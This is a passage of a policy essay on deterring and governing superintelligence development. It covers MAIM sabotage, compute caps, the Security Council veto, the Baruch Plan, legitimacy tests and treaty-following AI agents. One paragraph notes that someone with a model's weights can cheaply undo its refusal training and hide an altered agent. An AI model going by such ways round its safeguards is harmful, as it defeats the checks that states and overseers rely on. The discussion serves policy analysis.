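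The penalty may also be too small. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, who argue that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having rivals sabotage it, so it may as well try. In the deterrence condition, L is then only the money and effort that went into the failed project, while G may be world dominance. If L is a tenth of G, rivals have to stop more than 90 per cent of attempts. MIRI doubts that they could, because developers can repair the damage and start again. In the war games its essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed them. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

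To make the loss larger, a state would have to threaten things that have nothing to do with AI, which would increase the danger of escalation. Critics fear that a mistaken or exaggerated report could set off an exchange of attacks between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, and that MAIM would at least make each side's reactions easier to predict. They add that a state that continues despite sabotage has to spend heavily on protection, which slows it down and reveals its intentions. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the world would be calm without MAIM, but it doesn't show that governments would stop at the lower steps of escalation. Covert sabotage is also a poor way to send a message, since the target may mistake it for a fault or blame the wrong country.

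Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as its rival. It gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, it gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen, so on these figures MAIM would probably not restrain the leading power. The figures are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

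The standoff could also undermine other safeguards. Delaney suggests that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not want AI companies to have the strongest cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see into the companies' projects and disrupt them. But the same weaknesses would help thieves steal the models, which Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep away from terrorists.

Part of the disagreement concerns timing. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fear of sabotage to push wary rivals towards inspections and, eventually, enforceable agreements. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, where other states can see a violation long before anyone has a dangerous system. If the United States and China agreed on a limit of this kind, such as a compute cap, each would know what the other objected to, and neither would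 have to guess at the abilities of an unfinished model. The cap would help much less if each still decided alone whether the other had exceeded it.

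## Unequal power and the bodies that could authorise enforcement

If the United States and China agreed on a compute cap, each could punish the other for a breach, but most other countries could not punish either. The states best able to enforce a limit on AI development have the largest AI companies and the most control over chip supplies, and several have nuclear weapons. They could put great pressure on the state in the breach case, which has no nuclear weapons, but much less on the state in the exit case, which does. If the United States itself exceeded the cap, a coalition of small countries could do little beyond protesting. Critics therefore expect powerful states to enforce limits against weak states but not against themselves.

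Part of this complaint is about unequal treatment, since two states could do the same thing and only one would suffer for it. But a government may also resent living at the mercy of stronger states, even if they never use their strength against it.

### Domination between states

Political philosophers in the republican tradition use "domination" to mean living at another's mercy. They think people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, whether or not that person uses it. On this view, the kindly master in Abizadeh's example dominates his servant even when he leaves her alone.

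The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit applied the idea to states in his 2010 article *A Republican Law of Peoples*. He argued that other states, multinational companies and international bodies can all dominate a state. He thought weaker states should protect themselves by acting together and by taking disputes to international forums where governments have to give reasons that others can accept.

Suppose a country with a single AI research centre joins an agreement like the MIRI draft, which the two leading members, the United States and China, can amend without asking the others. The country obeys every rule and never faces sanctions. But its ministers know that the two governments could lower the limit next year and close the centre, so they hesitate to criticise either one at the UN.

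Having power over others isn't domination if there is a real check on that power. A tax inspector can make trouble for a shopkeeper, but the shopkeeper can appeal to a court that the inspector doesn't control, and the inspector has to pay taxes too. A coalition enforcing an AI limit would be closer to the inspector's position if an accused state could appeal to an independent panel that could also rule against the coalition's leaders.

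Pettit thought that only states that represent their people can claim protection from domination, which would exclude a dictatorship. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges this, arguing that whoever dominates an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, at least in their basic power to decide how to organise themselves politically. If that is right, a coalition can't dismiss the complaint of a one-party state such as China, or of a dictator in the breach case, just because nobody elected the government.

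The republican argument also gives weak states a reason to want a limit. A government that built a superintelligence and kept control of it could have far more unchecked power over foreigners than any coalition of inspectors would. A small country may have to choose between the inspectors and such a government, without being able to control either.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty openly divides states into two classes. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise in Article VI that every member would negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

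The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 in 2025, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has disarmed. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Its defenders answer that countries without the bomb benefit because their neighbours also go without it. The members agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, which suggests that most preferred an unequal treaty to no treaty.

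A compute cap would be formally fairer, since it would forbid large training runs in California as well as in Kenya, but the leading states would keep the models they had already trained. If the agreement also stopped research, as the MIRI draft would, their lead could last as long as the agreement did.

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, so a state without nuclear weapons can't easily show that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have broken it. An AI agreement could give the leading states two years either to switch off every model above the cap or to give other members access to those models on equal terms. If they did neither, the agreement could release the other members from the cap. Leading states confident of meeting the deadline would lose little by accepting such a clause.

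### What developing states and China want

Few developing countries have a company that could reach the cap in the three invented cases. Chatham House, a British think tank, reports that many put access to AI infrastructure, training data and computing power ahead of writing their own rules. It adds that middle powers have become less willing to accept strict governance because they fear losing access to the best technology.

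China has presented itself as the champion of these countries. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said all states should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution that had more than 140 sponsors and called for helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

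These statements are partly aimed at American export controls, and China would gain if the controls ended. They are also hard to reconcile with proposals for a US–China council, which would make China one of the two states deciding who gets chips. China has spent years demanding equal rights for developing countries, and it would have to explain to them why it had accepted a special position.

The demand for access is easier to reconcile with high limits than with low ones. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a university in Nairobi could train models for local languages or crop diseases and stay far below the cap. Under the MIRI draft's much lower limits, the university would have to declare even a modest cluster and seek approval for fairly small training runs. The draft's offer of access to members' clusters would help, but the university would depend on foreign governments to keep the machines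 available. A guaranteed share of computing time that no single member could cancel would meet the demand better than a general promise of help.

### Whether selective enforcement makes each act wrong

If the police in a town stopped only old cars for speeding, a driver doing 60 in a 30 zone outside a school could fairly complain that they ignored a new car doing the same. But he would still be endangering children, and the officer who stopped him would have done nothing wrong, because the unfairness lies in the policy of letting drivers of new cars go.

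Likewise, a training run that threatens millions of people doesn't become safer because a stronger state is getting away with a similar one. A coalition that can prevent only one of two disasters should usually prevent the one it can. And the risk of nuclear war can be a good reason to spare a nuclear-armed state from enforcement.

This defence works when the aim is to prevent harm, but less well for other aims. If the coalition wants to punish a breach or make every state carry a fair share of the burden, comparisons with other states matter a great deal. A weak state can reasonably object to a penalty from which its accusers have exempted themselves.

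The coalition's reason for choosing a target also matters. Suppose it ignores an ally's training run and sabotages an equally large one by a commercial rival. It could have stopped the ally's run simply by asking, so its claim to be acting out of fear is hard to believe. The sabotage then looks like an attempt to win a market, and that motive would not justify it even if every run had been dangerous.

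Selective enforcement may also achieve much less than it seems to. Suppose five states are each training a system with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and the coalition can stop only the weakest state. Stopping it cuts the total risk from about 4.9 per cent to about 3.9 per cent, which is nearly the full 1 point that its run posed. But if each run has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total falls only from about 97 per cent to about 94 per cent, because at least one of the other four will probably cause a catastrophe anyway. Coercing only the weak therefore delivers a smaller share of its apparent benefit when the systems are very dangerous, and the harm to the target is harder to justify.

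If governments conclude that nuclear weapons kept a developer safe, a state that fears a strike on its data centres would have a new reason to want them. A coalition that planned to spare nuclear powers every time would have to count this among the consequences of its policy, even though no single act of enforcement would be responsible for it.

Unequal enforcement makes the enforcers' motives suspect, even though it doesn't by itself make each act of enforcement wrong. Their claims would be easier to trust if a body they didn't control had to approve their actions.

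### The UN Security Council

The Security Council is the closest thing states have to a common authority on the use of force. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order provisional measures under Article 40, sanctions under Article 41 or military action under Article 42. All UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions.

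The Council could act in all three invented cases, including the outsider case, because a threat to the peace need not involve an armed attack or a broken treaty. The threat need not be intentional either. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although it responded with appeals for aid and imposed no penalties.

Article 40 is particularly well suited to an uncertain danger because provisional measures leave each side's legal rights unchanged. The Council could order a government to pause a training run for a month and admit inspectors without first ruling that the run was unlawful, and the government could still argue afterwards that it was lawful.

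The Council can also make rules for every state. In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, and that April the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires all states to pass laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. States didn't have to sign anything to be bound by it. A similar resolution could require every country to register its advanced chips and license large training runs, including the state in the outsider case, even if that state hadn't agreed to an AI treaty.

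Some governments disliked the Security Council making law this way. Pakistan voted for Resolution 1540 but objected to fifteen states legislating for the whole world. The five permanent members could accept the resolution fairly easily because it targeted terrorists and smugglers and did not restrict their own arsenals. A cap on AI training, by contrast, would restrict some of them more than anyone else.

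The main obstacle is the veto in the UN Security Council. Nine of the fifteen members must vote for a decision, and any permanent member can block it, so the United States and China could each veto action against themselves or a friendly state. A veto can also stop monitoring that is already under way. In March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew the expert panel that tracked violations of the sanctions on North Korea, but Russia, which had been buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal.

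The Council also has no fixed standard of evidence. It can send inspectors, as it did to Iraq, or hear a minister describe satellite photographs, as it did shortly before the invasion. Judges can't review its decisions. Buchanan and Keohane, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, criticised its secrecy and the lack of any check on the veto. They still judged it legitimate, partly because studies had found that UN peacekeeping does more good than harm. In their view, the Council's worst failures have come from doing nothing, as in Rwanda in 1994, so it can't claim to be the only body entitled to decide on intervention.

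The argument that others may act when the Security Council fails was about genocide and the overthrow of democracies, which outsiders can see happening. In a dispute over a training run, a government might veto action because it sincerely doubts the danger. That veto would be harder to call a failure by the Council, and a coalition could more easily claim a failure that hadn't occurred.

### The Baruch Plan

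In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed, presented a US plan for controlling atomic energy to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face swift and certain punishment, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect an offender. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

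Baruch had taken the idea of an authority from a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, then the under-secretary of state, and had added the penalties himself. Acheson thought the addition was a mistake. He reasoned that only war could punish a great power that broke the agreement, and that no treaty clause would make the other powers more willing to fight.

The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan to ban atomic weapons first and destroy all existing bombs within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. The Soviet Union refused to give up the veto, for reasons other governments could understand. It could usually count on only one other vote, Poland's, in a Security Council of eleven. Without the veto, a majority friendly to Washington could have ordered its punishment. The American plan would also have sent foreign inspectors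 all over a secretive country and let the United States keep its bombs until the final stage. The United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll that July.

Stalin was also building his own bomb, a less respectable reason to oppose the American plan, and many historians doubt that he would have stopped on any terms. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

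The veto looks like an unfair privilege to small countries that don't have one, but the Soviet Union in 1946 saw it as protection against a stronger rival with more allies. China could see it the same way in an AI agreement if most members were American allies. So a body without a veto would be fairer to weak states, but the second-strongest power might refuse to join. A compromise might remove the veto from decisions about facts, such as whether a training run exceeded the cap, and keep it for decisions to use force.

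Inspection would be as sensitive as it was then. Chatham House says that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to limit its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. Neither obstacle depends on how the members vote.

### Making states answer for their judgment

After the invasion of Iraq, Buchanan and Keohane looked for a way to permit preventive force without trusting the attacker. Under the scheme they proposed in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), a state that wanted to attack would first make a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body review the attack afterwards. If the review found that the attacker's claims had been false or its methods disproportionate,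 the attacker would face sanctions. States that had opposed action would also face sanctions if they turned out to have been wrong.

If these rules had bound the United States in 2003, its government would have known that inspectors would check Powell's claims and that it would have to pay if they were false, so it might have questioned the engineer first. In the breach case, the members would have to record their estimate of the training run's size and the reasons for it. If they destroyed the data centre and the logs showed a run just under the limit, they would owe compensation. If Russia, say, had blocked a strike by wrongly insisting that the site was a weather centre, it would have to pay.

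Penalising states afterwards for misjudging a strike would work badly for the danger that most worries supporters of a limit, a superintelligence that kills everybody. After a strike, reviewers could establish the size of the run, but not whether the finished system would have killed anyone, because it would never have existed. If states opposed a strike and the system then killed everybody, nobody would be left to penalise them. The threat of sanctions would therefore restrain the enforcers more than the states that wanted to let the run go ahead.

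It is also unclear who would impose sanctions on a superpower. It would help if a state that wanted to enforce the limits had to deposit a large sum with neutral countries before it acted, and lost the money if the review went against it. Small states might object that only rich countries could then afford to use force.

The philosopher Steven Lee's *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) disputed the claim that preventive force can sometimes be justified. One moral difficulty is that review by an approving body might make mistakes rarer but wouldn't justify killing the electricians in a data centre. The body would therefore still have to apply the usual tests of necessity and proportionality. The procedure only determines who may decide when those tests are met.

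If the Security Council blocked an attack, the 2004 scheme let the state take its case to a coalition of democracies. Buchanan and Keohane later became sceptical of such coalitions. Russia and China would probably treat one as a hostile alliance, which could also damage cooperation on trade or climate change. The problem is worse for AI because the coalition would exclude China but often have to judge its conduct.

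They preferred "precommitment regimes", in which a democratic government authorises chosen states in advance to intervene if someone overthrows it by violence. A legitimate government could cancel the authorisation at any time. A version for AI could help a government that had lost control of a data centre to rebels or criminals. It would not help in the breach case, because the government running the secret site would cancel the authorisation.

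A less formal arrangement might be easier to set up. In *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*, Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states set out in advance how they decide on drone strikes and publicly justify particular strikes afterwards, while an ombudsperson investigates and publicises abuses. An ombudsperson for AI enforcement couldn't fine anyone, but could make it harder for a government to repeat a claim that had proved false.

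### Testing a council led by the United States and China

The MIRI draft gives most decisions to the United States and China, at least at first. Whether that would give them a right to decide for others depends on what makes an international body legitimate. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule. A body has this right if it is morally justified in making rules and imposing penalties for breaking them, and if others have reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule.

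They don't think the consent of states is enough. A government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on, and a weak democracy hardly consents freely if staying out would ruin its economy. A world democracy isn't feasible either. They do, however, presume that a body is illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights continue to consent to it. To this they add three tests:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the body must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence.
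- Comparative benefit: it must provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and no feasible alternative should do much better.
- Institutional integrity: what it does must not differ grossly from its own goals and procedures.

A body doesn't have to pass every test perfectly. The more of them it meets, and the more fully, the stronger its claim.

A US–China council would do best on comparative benefit. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, only an agreement between these two states could stop its development, and the alternative might be a race with occasional sabotage. The council would do less well if a rival design offered the same protection with fewer drawbacks. Adding a few elected states and an independent technical panel might delay its decisions by days, which would matter in an emergency but not when setting next year's limits.

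The council's moral acceptability would depend on its conduct. One mistaken strike might not make it illegitimate, but it would be morally unacceptable if it kept bombing staffed buildings on weak evidence or cut off cloud services that hospitals relied on.

The council's weakest point is integrity. Its goal would be to stop superintelligence everywhere, yet each of the two leading developers could block any finding against itself. Buchanan and Keohane presume that a body is illegitimate if its own procedures predictably undermine its goals. They cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s systematically relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. The council would have the same defect if it sent inspectors to Kenya but overlooked AI development in California.

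Because outsiders often can't tell whether a body passes these tests, Buchanan and Keohane also require it to be open. It must give reliable information to those who hold it to account, justify its important decisions in public, and let people who are not in charge challenge who it answers to and the standards it is judged by. Persistently withholding information that critics need is enough to create a presumption against the body.

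An AI council would have good reason to keep some information secret, since a full account of why a training method was dangerous could teach others to use it. It could still publish the size of the training run, the kind of evidence it had and how each member voted, and let vetted experts from other countries see the rest. The power of two members to amend the agreement without the others would be harder to defend than this secrecy, because the other states would have no regular way to challenge who was in charge.

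Buchanan and Keohane allow an exception that supporters of the council could use. A body that fails one or two tests may still be legitimate if there is no workable alternative, the consequences of going without it would be severe enough, and it is able and willing to correct its faults. The threat of extinction would certainly be severe enough. But two governments that had given themselves a permanent veto would struggle to show that they were willing to correct the council's faults. Their claim would be stronger if their special powers lapsed after, say, three years unless the other members renewed them.

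Giving the council a narrower mandate would also help. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) recommends targeted agreements on separate problems, with AI in armed conflict as its example. A council that could only order inspections of very large data centres would have much less power over other countries than one that could ban research.

### AI agents that follow treaties

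States would need less coercion if some breaches were harder to carry out. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to obey instructions except where this would violate a particular treaty. If a minister in the breach case told such an agent to plan a secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP, it would refuse, and the minister would have to find people willing to do the work. The more AI research depends on such agents, the more this would slow a cheating state.

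The proposal is attractive because a government's own agents would enforce the treaty, without foreign troops or sanctions. It could also reduce the need for intrusive monitoring of what governments ask their agents to do. But other states would have to know that the agents were built this way and that the government had no others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo training that makes it refuse requests. A government prepared to hide a data centre could also hide an altered agent, so inspections would still be needed.

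The agents would also have to interpret the treaty, for example by deciding whether two linked training runs counted as a single run over the cap. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or creating special tribunals to settle such questions. If most agents came from American and Chinese companies, weaker states might reasonably want a say in how those agents interpret the rules. The proposal concentrates on agents that states use and leaves aside those of private companies, which do much of the training that a limit would cover.

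### Signs that a leading state will restrain itself

A rival may want to attack a leading AI power because it fears what that power would do with an overwhelming advantage. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use such an advantage to threaten other countries' survival. They say governments should consider this alongside other ways to avoid a war, but don't claim that it is the best one.

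Any state can promise not to attack, so a promise is credible only if the state would lose something by breaking it. Spending money up front to prove good intentions doesn't work well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aggressive state would gain 100 from dominating its rivals. If it could calm them by spending 30 now, it would do so, wait for its advantage and then attack. A peaceful state would spend the same 30, so the rivals couldn't tell the two apart. If the state instead placed 120 in a neutral fund and would lose it only by attacking, even an aggressive state would do better to keep its word.

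Making the loss large enough is difficult because a state with a superintelligence might care little about its reputation or about any sum of money that seems large today. Patell and Guest add that a new president may not share the old one's restraint, and that enormous power may change what leaders want.

They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make an attack on other states' sovereignty impossible or extremely difficult. For example, developers might build AI systems that refuse to help with such an attack. Nobody yet knows how to make these refusals reliable, or how to prove to a rival that no other system exists that would help. A milder step would be for developers to write respect for sovereignty into the documents describing how they want their models to behave. This would reassure rivals somewhat, though developers could later rewrite the documents.

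Even partial reassurance could be useful, because rivals are uncertain about several things. Suppose China thought there was a 30 per cent chance that AI could give a state overwhelming power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then try to destroy China's independence. Multiplying these gives a 6 per cent chance of the outcome China fears. If signs of American restraint lowered the last estimate from 40 to 20 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 3 per cent, which might be too low to justify risking a nuclear war.

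The state in the exit case left its agreement because it feared a rival's progress, so credible restraint by that rival might have kept it in. But signs of good intentions reduce fear without removing the power that causes it. In Pettit's terms, a state that can destroy its neighbours dominates them even if it has persuaded them that it won't attack. A working foreclosure guarantee would end that domination, and so would a limit that kept every state, including the enforcers, from gaining such power.
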